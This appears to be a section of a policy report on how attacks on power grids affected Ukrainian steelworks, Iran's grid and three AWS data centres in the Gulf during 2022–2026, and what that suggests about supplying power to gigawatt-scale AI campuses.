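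The threat delays repairs even when nobody is hurt. DTEK's crews cannot begin until the military and the emergency service allow them in, and they leave at every air-raid alert. In 2022 and 2023 the speed of repair depended mainly on spare parts and skilled workers. By late 2026 it also depended on how many hours a day crews could work safely at a site.

### The autumn of 2026

Russia resumed mass attacks on the power system at the end of the summer. By 10 October, damaged high-voltage lines made it hard to move electricity between regions, and parts of Kyiv had emergency power cuts, according to UNN's *In Kyiv, the connection of additional electrical installations will be expedited* (2026).

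On 3 November Russia struck power stations, substations and transmission lines in ten regions. Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026) reports that the attack stopped three of DTEK's thermal stations. Raids in early November reportedly left 80 to 85 percent of people in Kyiv without electricity, and some residents began to leave the city. In the week to 9 November, officials recorded 219 cases of damage to energy sites, including oil and gas facilities.

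The nuclear stations cut their output the day after the attack because damage to substations had left the network unable to carry all their power. Russia had not hit a reactor. Khmelnytskyi, in the west, was among the stations affected, and Ukraine reported the attack to the IAEA, according to UA.News' *Russian Strike Damaged a Power Facility* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine says nuclear plants cut generating capacity after Russian attacks* (2026) reports that the ministry said the stations would return to normal as crews repaired the grid. Another attack on 20 November forced the stations to cut output again and caused emergency power cuts in the western regions of Lviv, Zakarpattia and Ivano-Frankivsk, according to UNN's *Nuclear power plants reduced generation due to Russia's massive attack* (2026).

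Hennadii Riabtsev, a Ukrainian energy expert, explained that reducing a nuclear unit's output is different from shutting it down. The grid operator may tell a one-gigawatt unit to send out only 500 megawatts while its reactor keeps running, Kárpátalja.ma's *Csökkentették az ukrán atomerőművek teljesítményét* reports. He added that Ukraine was generating more power than it consumed and could not deliver it all. Power cuts were holding consumption well below demand, so this surplus doesn't show that Ukraine could generate enough to meet demand. Still, after two years of attacks aimed mainly at power stations, damage to the network was again keeping Ukraine from using power it had available.

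DiXi's mildest forecast for the winter left out this effect. If attacks intensified, DiXi expected the peak shortfall to rise from 2.57 gigawatts to as much as 5.67, with some shortage in 68 percent of hours. A long cold spell would add another gigawatt. Attacks did intensify, and the network damage adds to the forecast shortfall.

In early December, damaged lines could not carry enough electricity to the Dnipropetrovsk region, according to UA.News' *In Dnipro, Russian attacks damaged six DTEK facilities* (2026). Fewer lines were sharing the load, and if one had overloaded and switched itself off, its share would have moved to the others and could have overloaded them too. So Ukrenergo cut off customers to protect the equipment that still worked. In Kyiv, a new attack and a cold snap together lengthened the outages, according to UA.News' *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv*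 (2026).

In the first three days of December Russia struck energy sites more than 40 times, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026). On 3 December most regions had hourly outage schedules, and industry had separate power limits. The next day Ukrenergo extended "round-the-clock outages" to most regions, which almost certainly means that rotating cuts applied at all hours, not that those regions had no electricity all day.

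### A grid that still works

By the spring of 2026 Russia had attacked Ukraine's energy sector more than 5,900 times since the invasion, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine. By September it had damaged 1,613 energy facilities, according to Censor.NET's *Russia has damaged 1,613 Ukrainian energy facilities* (2026). Russia had occupied the largest nuclear station and hit every other power station at least once. At the lowest point, it had cut the capacity available on demand to about a quarter of its pre-war level. Boilers were nonetheless heating nearly 94 percent of Ukraine's homes in mid-November. In December the grid operator, Ukrenergo, was still rationing electricity by timetable, which is possible only while stations and lines across most of the country work as one system. After more than four years of strikes, Russia has made electricity scarce and unreliable, but the national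 grid still runs.

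## Ukraine's steelworks and other large power users

Ukraine's grid has survived, but a working grid can still give a particular customer very little power. S&P Global (2023) reported an estimate by two researchers, based on cash-machine failures and card payments, that Ukrainian businesses lost about 15 percent of their productive time to outages in December 2022. That winter, a blackout left the ArcelorMittal steelworks in Kryvyi Rih with only 60 megawatts. Its chief executive, Mauro Longobardo, told the trade site Ukrainian Metal that the plant uses 400 to 450 megawatts at full load.

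Steelworks and mines are the closest equivalent in wartime Ukraine to a gigawatt data centre campus. They work very differently, but the grid operator faces the same choice of whether to keep supplying hundreds of megawatts to one customer while homes have no power.

### Kryvyi Rih in the first winter

The Kryvyi Rih works mines iron ore, smelts it in blast furnaces and turns the iron into steel and rolled products. Coke, a fuel made from coal, supplies most of the heat in the furnaces, but the mines, pumps and rolling mills need electricity. When the national grid collapsed on 23 November 2022, the company had to bring all 106 miners who were underground to the surface. It stopped making and rolling steel and put a blast furnace on standby. S&P Global's *Blackout halts Ukraine's largest standalone steelworks* (2022) reported the next day that the works could not get enough power to run at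 even a fifth of capacity, and that the limited supply was going to households.

The blackout caused only part of the drop from more than 400 megawatts to 60. Output was already very low because Russia had blockaded the Black Sea ports and European demand for steel was weak. At 20 to 25 percent of capacity, the works needed only 100 to 120 megawatts, so the blackout took away about half the power the works could have used at the time.

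The blast furnace stood idle for seven days. When a restart became possible, there was still too little power to run everything, so managers started the machinery in turns. They had to choose between running another furnace and making sinter, the baked ore that feeds the furnaces. At one point the works had only five days' stock of iron ore concentrate. Longobardo said in S&P Global's *Metals and the invasion* (2023) that by February 2023 the works was running one of its smaller blast furnaces, while mining and rolling depended on how much electricity was available.

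Backup generators could not make up the shortfall. An employee of another mill told S&P Global that one rolling shop may need 15 megawatts, while a typical backup generator supplies half a megawatt and burns 100 litres of diesel an hour. The shop would therefore need 30 generators. Kryvyi Rih would have needed about 200 to supply 100 megawatts, and they would have burned nearly half a million litres of diesel a day.

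The steel group Metinvest made emergency stops for lack of power for the first time since the invasion, according to Ukrainian Metal, and then had to work within power limits that could change daily. All its affected plants soon restarted except Kametstal, in the city of Kamianske. According to Eurometal's *Kametstal halts production, Ferrexpo output suffers amid blackouts*, another firm temporarily closed a mine because of falling output and limited energy, while the mining company Ferrexpo kept supplying customers from its stockpile of finished iron ore. A stockpile like this can hide a short stoppage from customers.

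### How Ukraine rations industry

Ukraine rations electricity to industry through both scheduled hourly cuts and limits on how many megawatts a firm may draw. A limit lets a plant keep pumps and other essential equipment running and choose what else to switch off, whereas an hourly cut stops everything that has no other supply.

On 26 January 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) announced hourly power cuts in every region for all types of consumer, and capacity limits for industry and business. Both were still in force nationwide on 11 February. By 23 March they applied only from 17:00 to 22:00, according to the ministry. A factory that could move its heaviest work to the night or the middle of the day would then have lost much less production than in January.

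Companies can also avoid the restrictions by importing a large enough share of their electricity. The government announced on 22 December 2023 that industrial users could import power to keep working during a shortage, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Economy's *Businesses will be able to import electricity to ensure stable operations* (2023). The government has changed the required share several times since.

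Bukvy's *Ukraine's goverment to ease power outage rules for businesses* gives the early thresholds as 30 percent of consumption from May to September 2023 and 50 percent from October 2023 to April 2024. The first period ended before the ministry's announcement, so the figures may have been summer and winter rates. From June 2024 the threshold was 80 percent, and the government soon extended the exemption to firms that generated at least 80 percent of their own power.

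In November 2024 the government lowered the import threshold to 60 percent of a firm's hourly consumption, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Cabinet of Ministers has changed the rule* (2024). In August 2026 the government restored the 80 percent threshold. Shmyhal said the aim was to encourage imports and small local power plants, according to razomua.media's *Government Raises the Bar for Business Without Power Cuts*. A company can now reach 80 percent by combining imports with its own generation, or buy from gas-fired plants connected to the same local distribution network.

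The higher threshold leaves more domestic electricity for other users. A plant using 100 megawatts can take at most 20 from Ukrainian power stations under the 80 percent rule and 40 under the 60 percent rule. But the exemption covers only deliberate restrictions. Komersant Ukrainian's *A Reliable Power Supply Instead of Blackout Schedules* notes that a firm that meets the threshold can still lose power if an attack damages the lines that serve it.

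A one-gigawatt campus that relied on imports would have had to bring in 800 megawatts, nearly two-fifths of the roughly 2.1 gigawatts that Ukraine was allowed to import. That much import capacity sometimes went unused, but whenever imports reached the limit, the campus would have left less power for other buyers.

### When electricity costs too much

The exemption was most useful to companies that could afford imported power. Kryvyi Rih paid about $120 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter of 2024 and $230 in February 2026, with peaks of $370, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The largest metallurgical plant is halting production at its factory*. Electricity and gas made up about 40 percent of its production costs, up from 18 percent in 2020, Longobardo said in an interview summarised in SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih struggles with energy costs and CBAM impact* (2026). Gas had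 also become much more expensive, so attacks on the power system can't account for the whole increase.

Importing also carried risks. A company manager told Interfax-Ukraine that import contracts were very short and that the works had several times failed to use all the electricity it had ordered. Its trader had sold the rest on the market for nothing, so the company had paid for power it did not receive, and it still had to cut production. A plant can meet an hourly import share only if it can predict its consumption, which is difficult when machines keep stopping.

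In February 2026 the company announced that it would close its foundry and mechanical plant, with the loss of 1,700 jobs. Interfax-Ukraine's *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih to shut down Foundry and Mechanical Plant* (2026) mentioned the cost of electricity in its headline. The company blamed another closure, of the mill that made billets for further rolling, mainly on the European Union's new charge on carbon-intensive imports (CBAM) and called electricity an additional factor, according to Reuters' *ArcelorMittal shuts Ukraine unit as EU green rules, war hit costs* (2026). Reuters also reported that Ferrexpo had halted mining and furloughed part of its workforce, citing disrupted electricity supply.

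A gigawatt campus would pay about $5.5 million a day for electricity at $230 per megawatt-hour. A developer with an urgent project might be more willing to pay that than a steelmaker, whose customers can buy from other countries.

### Zaporizhstal's two blackouts

Zaporizhstal, a steelworks in the city of Zaporizhzhia that Metinvest partly owns, lost all outside power twice in sixteen days. On 23 December 2025 its staff used alternative power sources to shut down production safely, according to Metinvest's *Zaporizhstal Completely De‑Energised After Massive Russian Strikes* (2025). On 25 December the regional military administration's spokesman said the works was running again, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Zaporizhstal resumed operations after Russian strikes on the power grid* (2025).

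A drone attack on 7 January blacked out the region and stopped Zaporizhstal again. SteelOrbis' *Ukraine's AM Kryvyi Rih and Zaporizhstal restoring operations after power outages* reports that by 9 January the plant was slowly restarting with its own power sources and returning grid supply. Neither Zaporizhstal nor Kryvyi Rih, where parts of the works had stopped temporarily, reported damage to equipment. On-site generation did not keep Zaporizhstal producing, but it protected the equipment well enough for the works to restart within days.

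Despite outages and shelling, Zaporizhstal made 3.21 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, by its own account. Kryvyi Rih made 1.69 million, slightly more than in 2024 but only about a third of its output before the invasion. It had planned to keep two blast furnaces running continuously but could not. SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih reports higher output for 2025 despite wartime constraints* (2026) lists power shortages among the reasons, along with high prices, transport costs and difficult export markets. The contrast with Zaporizhstal also suggests that electricity was not Kryvyi Rih's only problem.

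### Stoppages with other causes

Kryvyi Rih had stopped several times for reasons unrelated to the grid. A week after the invasion, ArcelorMittal decided to idle all the blast furnaces for safety, and said that doing so without damaging them would take seven to ten days (ArcelorMittal, 2022). It partly restarted steelmaking on 12 April. In August 2022 it suspended ore mining for three months because demand had fallen and transport had become too expensive, according to S&P Global (2022).

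In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam threatened the water supply of ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih. The company suspended steelmaking and rolling but kept the blast furnaces and coke ovens running, according to Fastmarkets' *Russia's blowing up of hydroelectric power plant in Nova Kakhovka*. In 2024 output recovered to half its pre-war level before weak markets and high electricity costs led to another cut. In May 2026 the company suspended steelmaking again after strikes on a bridge cut the rail route to the Black Sea ports, according to SMM's *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih Suspends Steel Production Due to Severe Logistics Disruptions* (2026).

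From August 2026 Russia hit the steelworks themselves. The length of the stoppages shows how much this differed from attacks on the grid:

| Plant | Stopped from | Cause | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvyi Rih | 3 March 2022 | Safety after the invasion | Partial restart after 40 days |
| Kryvyi Rih | 23 November 2022 | Loss of grid power | Blast furnace idle for 7 days |
| Zaporizhstal | 23 December 2025 | Loss of grid power | About 2 days |
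| Zaporizhstal | 7 January 2026 | Loss of grid power | Restarting after 2 days |
| Kryvyi Rih | 5 May 2026 | Damage to the rail link | At least 4 days |
| Zaporizhstal | 11 August 2026 | Missile damage to the plant | Indefinite |
| Kametstal | 5 September 2026 | Missile damage to the plant | No restart by late September |
| Kryvyi Rih | August to September 2026 | Missile damage to the plant | No restart planned until the war ends |

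Zaporizhstal's output fell only modestly during the power shortages. It averaged about 234,000 tonnes of steel a month from January to July 2026, a period that included the January blackout and a winter of rationing. That was 13 percent below the 2025 average. In August it made 46,000 tonnes. Zaporizhstal (2026) blamed the 11 August attack, which damaged its blast furnace operations and energy facilities. Metinvest restarted one furnace, but another strike stopped it after about ten hours, according to SteelOrbis' *Metinvest*. The company says that Russia fired 17 missiles at the works in four attacks, killing eight employees and injuring 31.

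The power supply does not explain these shutdowns. On 10 September, when both Zaporizhstal and Kametstal were closed, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) expected no restrictions on electricity.

Four missile attacks on ArcelorMittal's steelworks in Kryvyi Rih killed six employees and stopped iron and steel production. In October the company began a cold shutdown, which takes about two months and prepares the equipment for long-term preservation, according to Kefeli (2026), in *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih begins cold shutdown process following Russian missile attacks*. It expects to keep about 1,500 of its roughly 16,000 workers to look after the site. Oleksandr Vilkul, the head of the city's defence council, claimed that the real reason for the shutdown was economic, according to SteelOrbis' *ArcelorMittal Kryvyi Rih plans to complete cold shutdown by year-end* (2026). ArcelorMittal replied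 that it could no longer operate the plant safely. Cost may well have made the company less willing to repair the works and restart production, but it had kept making steel through the power shortages and stopped after the missiles hit.

### The protected list

Ukraine's government can keep a large user supplied while others are cut off. In May 2024 it adopted rules for setting consumption limits and a list of priority users, which covers military units, hospitals, public authorities, defence companies and businesses crucial to food, economic or energy security, according to UNN's *The Government has determined the list of facilities*. The last category is broad enough to include an AI campus if ministers considered it important.

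On 9 December 2025, as attacks continued, the government ordered a review of the enterprises that operators were not allowed to cut off, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt allows companies with state share of over 50% to import electricity*. A working group that included the defence ministry and the grid operator found that at least 800 megawatts could be freed, which Ukraine's Ministry of Energy said would shorten outages for households and industry. A one-gigawatt data centre campus added to the list would have used more than those 800 megawatts.

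In November 2022 Ukraine gave households priority over steelworks, and the works at Kryvyi Rih got only the power that remained. A government that believed an AI project would decide a war, or a contest with a rival, could instead ration homes more heavily to keep the computers running. Ukraine's steelworks never had that priority, so they are better evidence of what happens to a large user whose power the state is willing to cut than of how long the state could keep one running.

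## The 2026 Iran war: a dispersed grid and three Amazon data centres

Ukraine's steelworks usually recovered from power cuts within days, but missile hits closed some of them for months or longer. The 2026 Iran war allows a similar comparison between attacks on a grid and attacks on data centres, although the damaged grid and the damaged data centres were on opposite sides. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. Iranian officials say that the bombing hit more than 2,000 points on the electricity network but that most power cuts ended within an hour. On the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover some of the data stored there.

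### A grid of about 150 stations

Iraq had 19 main power stations in 1991, and the largest held about 14 percent of national capacity. Iran has between 130 and 150, most of them gas-fired. The largest can produce 2,868 megawatts, about 3 percent of the national total of nearly 100,000, according to *Iran's electric grid is one of the most decentralised in the world* (Aris, 2026). Patricia Marins, a military analyst quoted there, estimates that the five to ten largest stations together hold less than 15 to 20 percent. By her estimate, destroying all ten would leave at least four-fifths of Iran's generating capacity.

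The stations feed an interconnected network with up to 5,000 large and medium substations, according to TRT World's *Trump has threatened to obliterate Iran’s power grid* (2026). Operators can reroute power when a station or line fails, and some regions can separate from the national grid and run on local stations.

Marins thinks Iran's grid looks as if its builders had a war with the United States in mind. Oral Toga, of the Centre for Iranian Studies in Ankara, agrees only in part. He told TRT World that geography, sanctions that blocked large integrated projects, and the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s shaped the grid. After watching the bombing of Iraq in 1991, Iran also deliberately added back-up capacity and protected important sites. He called the result "neither war-proof nor one that will collapse quickly".

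Dispersal can't fully explain why a grid survives. Aris contrasts Iran's grid with Ukraine's, which he calls heavily centralised, but Ukraine's still works after more than four years of strikes. He also writes that NATO destroyed 80 percent of Serbia's power sector, but that was the share of the country that lost power at the worst moment.

Iran also lacked the large surplus of generating capacity that had helped Iraq and Ukraine. It had cut power to homes and factories in turns almost every summer since 2020, and demand exceeded supply by 12 gigawatts at the 2023 summer peak, according to US government figures cited in Libnanews' *Iran*. Its grid was hard to black out, but losing any station in summer would lengthen the existing cuts.

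### The threats against the power stations

On 2 March Iran partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil trade. On 21 March President Donald Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait. If it refused, he wrote, the United States would "hit and obliterate" Iran's power plants, "starting with the biggest one first". He moved the deadline to 28 March and then to 6 April.

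Iran threatened to respond in kind by attacking power stations and desalination plants across the Gulf. The Indian Express' *War in West Asia* reported that the threat also covered IT infrastructure linked to the United States and Israel. Toga thought the Gulf states had more to lose than Iran because they rely on a few very large power stations, many of which also produce drinking water.

It is hard to tell whether this threat held Trump back. He attributed his first postponement to productive talks, which Tehran denied holding. The same question arose in August, when Gulf officials told the news agency AFP that Iran had warned it could attack their power and water plants. Trump had threatened new strikes and then called them off, according to Pandey's *Iran Threatened To 'Black Out' West Asia*. A state that threatens a rival's electricity to stop an AI project would have to expect similar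 threats against its own grid or its allies' grids.

By 6 April Trump was warning that every power plant and bridge in Iran could be destroyed within four hours if Iran did not negotiate by the following evening. Destroying all 150 power stations in that time would mean destroying one about every 96 seconds, not counting the bridges. The Wall Street Journal concluded that bombing power stations would not fully cut off electricity to Iran's armed forces, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *트럼프 “4시간 만에 완전파괴” 장담했지만···분산된 이란 발전소, 군용전력 완전차단 어려워*. Umud Shokri, a researcher at George Mason University, told the newspaper that military sites had back-up generators or other supplies. He added that cutting power to a military site without affecting civilians would be very hard, as the Pentagon had conceded about Iraq.

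Some commentators suggested graphite munitions, which NATO had used to short-circuit Serbia's grid. *Una bomba de grafito para cortar la energía*, from the Spanish broadcaster laSexta, presented them as a way to black out part of Iran without lasting damage to world energy supplies, and estimated that restoring power would take 48 hours or more. Serbian crews probably restarted their equipment in 15 hours after the first graphite attack. Nobody has shown that the United States used these munitions in the spring of 2026. In November, photographs circulated online that seemed to show filaments hanging from power lines in Iran's Khuzestan province. The Russian site RuNews24 discussed them in *Графитовая атака на Иран* (2026) but did not claim to have verified them.

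Trump had threatened a campaign against Iran's power stations, but the ceasefire came before the United States began it. So although Iran's grid took considerable damage, it never faced the kind of attack that shut down Iraq's in 1991.

### What Iran says it lost

On 22 April, Iran's deputy energy minister, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, told the news agency Tasnim that the attacks had targeted more than 2,000 points in the electricity system and killed 12 of its workers. He said most outages had ended in less than an hour thanks to a workforce of about 150,000, with 30,000 on duty around the clock (Yeni Şafak, *Over 2,000 Iranian power grid sites hit in US-Israeli attacks*, 2026).

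One outage fits this description. *Tehran briefly loses power after strikes as peace push ramps up* (Sykes and Tarek, 2026) reports that strikes on 29 March cut power in parts of Tehran and the neighbouring province of Alborz, and that it was largely back within an hour. But this information came from Iran's state news agency, so it does not independently confirm the minister's claim.

The minister did not explain what he meant by a "point". Iran has at most 150 power stations, so nearly all of the 2,000 points must have been lines, substations or smaller equipment. The US military said it had struck more than 11,000 targets by 28 March, and many of the points may have been close to one of those targets. Rerouting can quickly restore power after this kind of damage.

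| 2026 | What Iranian officials reported | What the figure probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Over 2,000 points hit | Damaged places of any size, most of them on the network |
| 7 June | Over 7,000 MW heavily damaged, over 2,500 MW of it repaired | Damage to power stations, and two months of repairs |
| July | About 4,200 MW lost, over 2,000 places damaged | Capacity still missing |
| Late November | 4,200 MW lost | Probably the July figure again |

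The June figures came from Rajabi Mashhadi, who did not say where the damaged stations were, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*. The 4,200 megawatts came from Mohammad Allahdad, the head of the state electricity company, Tavanir, in an IranWire report carried by Hindustan Times. The two accounts could both be right if Allahdad was counting only what was still out of service, although he didn't describe it that way. Subtracting 2,500 from 7,000 leaves 4,500, and a few more weeks of repairs could account for the other 300.

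On these figures, bombing badly damaged about 7 percent of Iran's capacity, compared with the 88 percent that it damaged or cut off in Iraq. Crews had repaired more than a third of the 7 percent by early June. It's not clear how so much generating capacity was attacked when Trump kept postponing his attack on the power stations. Part of the explanation may be that Israel was bombing petrochemical complexes and steelworks in the same weeks, and such plants often have their own power stations.

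All of this comes from the Iranian side. During the bombing, Iran had reason to present its grid as resilient. After the ceasefire began, it also had reason to stress the damage, because it was demanding war reparations. Allahdad put the financial damage at more than 60 trillion tomans, which Tavanir converted to about $1 billion at the free-market rate. At the late November rate, 60 trillion tomans was worth about $200 million. The currency had fallen since July, but probably not to a fifth of its value, so at least one of the two reported amounts, in tomans or in dollars, is doubtful.

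### The summer strikes

The United States and Iran resumed attacks in the second week of July, when air conditioning pushes Iran's electricity demand towards its peak. On 22 July Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or a power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the strait, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Iransk offiser truer med gjengjeldelse dersom USA angriper kraftverk*. A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards replied that Iran would cut off electricity to America's allies.

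Iran's energy ministry asked people in the southern provinces to use less electricity because of extreme heat and attacks on power infrastructure. It did not say whether the attacks had hit stations, lines or something else. Residents of several cities reported power cuts lasting hours, much longer than those Rajabi Mashhadi had described in April.

The difference doesn't necessarily mean the July strikes did more damage. In March and early April, spring weather keeps Iran's demand low, and operators could replace a lost station with idle ones. In July they had no spare stations, and Iran was short of power in that month even before the war. The 4,200 missing megawatts would have added about a third to a shortfall like that of 2023. Allahdad also said the damage had weakened the grid and affected how quickly crews could restore service during peak demand.

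### Short of fuel in winter

On 22 November Iran began rationing electricity again. Allahdad blamed the fuel supply and said some areas would lose power for about two hours every other day and others for up to two hours daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*. The cuts started in large cities and were due to cover the whole country from 1 December. In Tehran they lasted two hours, three times a week, according to the Associated Press report *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (Naharnet, 2026). Households there lost power for six hours a week, less than Ukraine's operators had planned for 13 January alone.

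A gas shortage is a better explanation for these cuts than damaged power stations, because Iran needs less generating capacity in winter than in summer, but more gas. Gas produces 86 percent of Iran's electricity, and in cold weather power stations have to share it with homes that burn it for heating. The government warned that the country could be short of 430 million cubic metres of gas a day this winter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock*.

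By a rough calculation, replacing the missing 4,200 megawatts would take about 25 million cubic metres of gas a day, if the stations ran around the clock at 40 percent efficiency. The forecast gas shortage is 17 times as large. Repairing every damaged power station would not end the November cuts, because Iran could not fuel the repaired stations.

The war also caused some of the gas shortage. The attacks damaged four gas-processing plants, which clean raw gas before it enters the pipelines. Iran has struggled to restore the capacity it lost in March at South Pars, its giant offshore gas field, according to The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian said the attack on gas infrastructure had made the winter harder. But Iran had rationed power in recent years because of fuel shortages, and it had too little storage to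 save summer gas for the winter. Neither the World Bank nor Tavanir has published figures showing how many of the November cuts are due to the war, according to Libnanews.

Iran's fuel shortage shows that the effects of an attack on energy supplies can outlast the repair of the grid. Bombs hit South Pars in March, when the weather was mild, and the lost capacity contributed to power cuts eight months later. A similar shortage would also affect a data centre campus with its own gas turbines, unless the campus had priority for gas.

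Homes and factories competed for the remaining power, as they had in Ukraine, but Pezeshkian seems to have favoured the factories. He asked households to use less so that industry could keep working and people could keep their jobs. A member of parliament claimed that electricity shortages had already eliminated 600,000 jobs in six months. That figure is hard to verify, and the US Navy's blockade of Iran's ports since April had also hurt the economy.

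A one-gigawatt campus in Iran would use about 1 percent of the country's installed capacity. The government could probably have kept it running through November by slightly lengthening other customers' power cuts, if it had enough gas and the power lines to the site still worked.

### Three data centres on 1 March

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing and storage to other companies. It groups its data centres into regions, each with several "availability zones". These are separate sites, usually within about 100 kilometres of one another, that have their own power, cooling and network connections. Customers can copy their data and programs to more than one zone so that a fire or failed generator at one site does not stop their work. The UAE and Bahrain regions each had three zones.

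On 1 March drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

Data centres have diesel generators to keep them running through power cuts, and three ran on theirs after the North Hyde substation fire in London. In the UAE, the fire was inside the data centre. Firefighters had to shut off the electricity to work safely, including the supply from the generators, so even intact back-up equipment could not be used.

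Water then damaged equipment that the drones and the fire had not. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* cites an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that described significant structural damage at one UAE site, water inside the building and a failure of the cooling system. The document listed 14 racks of rented servers as out of action and five others as affected. A large data centre can hold thousands of racks, so if the count was complete, most of the computers stopped because the building around them no longer worked. However, the document may have been written before engineers knew how much the water had damaged.

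The strikes in the UAE disabled two of the three AWS zones there on the same day. This was much worse than losing them one at a time would have been, because AWS designs many of its services to keep running if one zone fails. Its usual storage service keeps copies of each file in several zones, but the surviving zone could not do the work of all three or supply data that existed only in the others.

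### Nine months of repair

The damage got worse after the first strikes, especially in Bahrain.

| 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two sites hit, two of three zones disabled | One site damaged by a nearby strike |
| Late March to April | Repairs under way | More drone activity; a second zone fails and the region goes offline |
| 30 April | AWS expects repairs to take several more months | Region offline |
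| 15 September | Data held only in one zone beyond recovery; work continues on the other two | Data held only in the region beyond recovery |
| Next news due | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

On 30 April AWS listed 37 of its UAE services as disrupted and had suspended billing in the region, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS told customers to move whatever they could access to other regions and to restore the rest from back-ups elsewhere.

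In September, AWS said it could not restore resources and data held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain, and that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS's services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The affected sites were still offline, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

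The September announcement was still the latest news from AWS when EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reviewed the Gulf in late October. AWS does not appear to have announced a restoration since. In early December 2026, nine months after the strikes, the Bahrain region and part of the UAE region still seem to be out of service, with no public date for their return.

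The Iranian news agency ABNA describes an even worse position in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*. It cites a Wall Street Journal count that AWS had restored only five of more than 130 services in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. The count may be right, but ABNA has an interest in making the strikes look devastating. ABNA also claims that OpenAI's five-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi had stopped completely, but EnterpriseAM reports that construction was continuing and that the developer expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts before the end of 2026.

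Several things could have slowed the repairs. Builders had to make the structure safe, dry it out and replace electrical and cooling equipment before customers could return. Attacks on Bahrain continued during the repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to ship. AWS also had little commercial reason to hurry, because it could serve its customers from other regions and risked losing expensive equipment if Iran struck again. A government racing to train an AI model might have accepted that risk.

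Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully restored. According to the AWS statement quoted by Haranas, most customers had resumed work in other regions by September, using back-ups or data they could still reach. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) explains that customers with no copies elsewhere lost their data permanently.

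### What the comparison can support

The "within an hour" figure for Iran measures how long customers were without power, while the "nine months" figure for Amazon measures how long the equipment has been broken. Careem's overnight move is a better comparison with the hour in Iran. Careem and Iran's grid operators both restored service by switching to equipment that still worked, although moving computing to another country took longer and only worked for companies that had copies of their data.

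Repair times also differed widely. Iran says that crews returned more than a third of the badly damaged generating capacity to the grid within two months. AWS gave up on recovering data from its worst-hit UAE site after six months, but it was still working on the other two UAE zones, so a single figure for Amazon would be misleading. Iran could start with its least damaged stations, while Amazon had only a handful of sites.

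A more basic limit of the comparison is that nobody in this war cut the public electricity supply to a large data centre and observed how long it stayed off. The bombing of Iran shows how a dispersed national grid copes with scattered damage, and the drone strikes in the Gulf show what a direct hit does to a data centre. Advocates of cutting off a campus's power would need evidence from a case between these, such as an attack on the lines and substations that serve a single site.

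A gigawatt AI campus would also be many times larger than the sites that Iran hit. Amazon does not publish those sites' power use, but cloud data centres of this kind usually draw tens of megawatts. The planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi covers 26 square kilometres, or about five square kilometres per gigawatt if the buildings are evenly spread. Damage like that of 1 March would close one or two buildings out of dozens, and the rest could keep running if they did not depend on the same power or cooling equipment. But a campus of that size has few substitutes. Careem could move to another region because its software needed only a small share of the computers there, but no cloud company keeps a spare gigawatt of AI chips idle.

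Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets", large industrial buildings that are hard to protect against drones. He has long argued against building American AI data centres in the Gulf. Protecting a site is possible but adds to its cost, and boards have become more cautious about new projects in the region.

The UAE is considering a different remedy, according to a Reuters report cited by EnterpriseAM. It might spread data centres across the country, much as Iran's generating capacity is spread over 150 stations, instead of putting all five gigawatts on one campus. The plan is not final, and it would not change the first phase, a one-gigawatt campus called Stargate UAE that is already under construction on a single site.

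## How a gigawatt AI campus gets its power and what it does when supply fails

A campus that generates its own electricity can keep working when the public grid fails, at least for a while. In late 2026, some of the largest AI sites buy most of their power, others generate much of it, and many are moving towards a mixture. Their owners have mostly chosen whichever source they could get soonest.

### What the largest campuses run on

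Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks them by IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware needs at full load. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, lists Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which seems to be more recent, lists Colossus 2 first at 1,246 megawatts.

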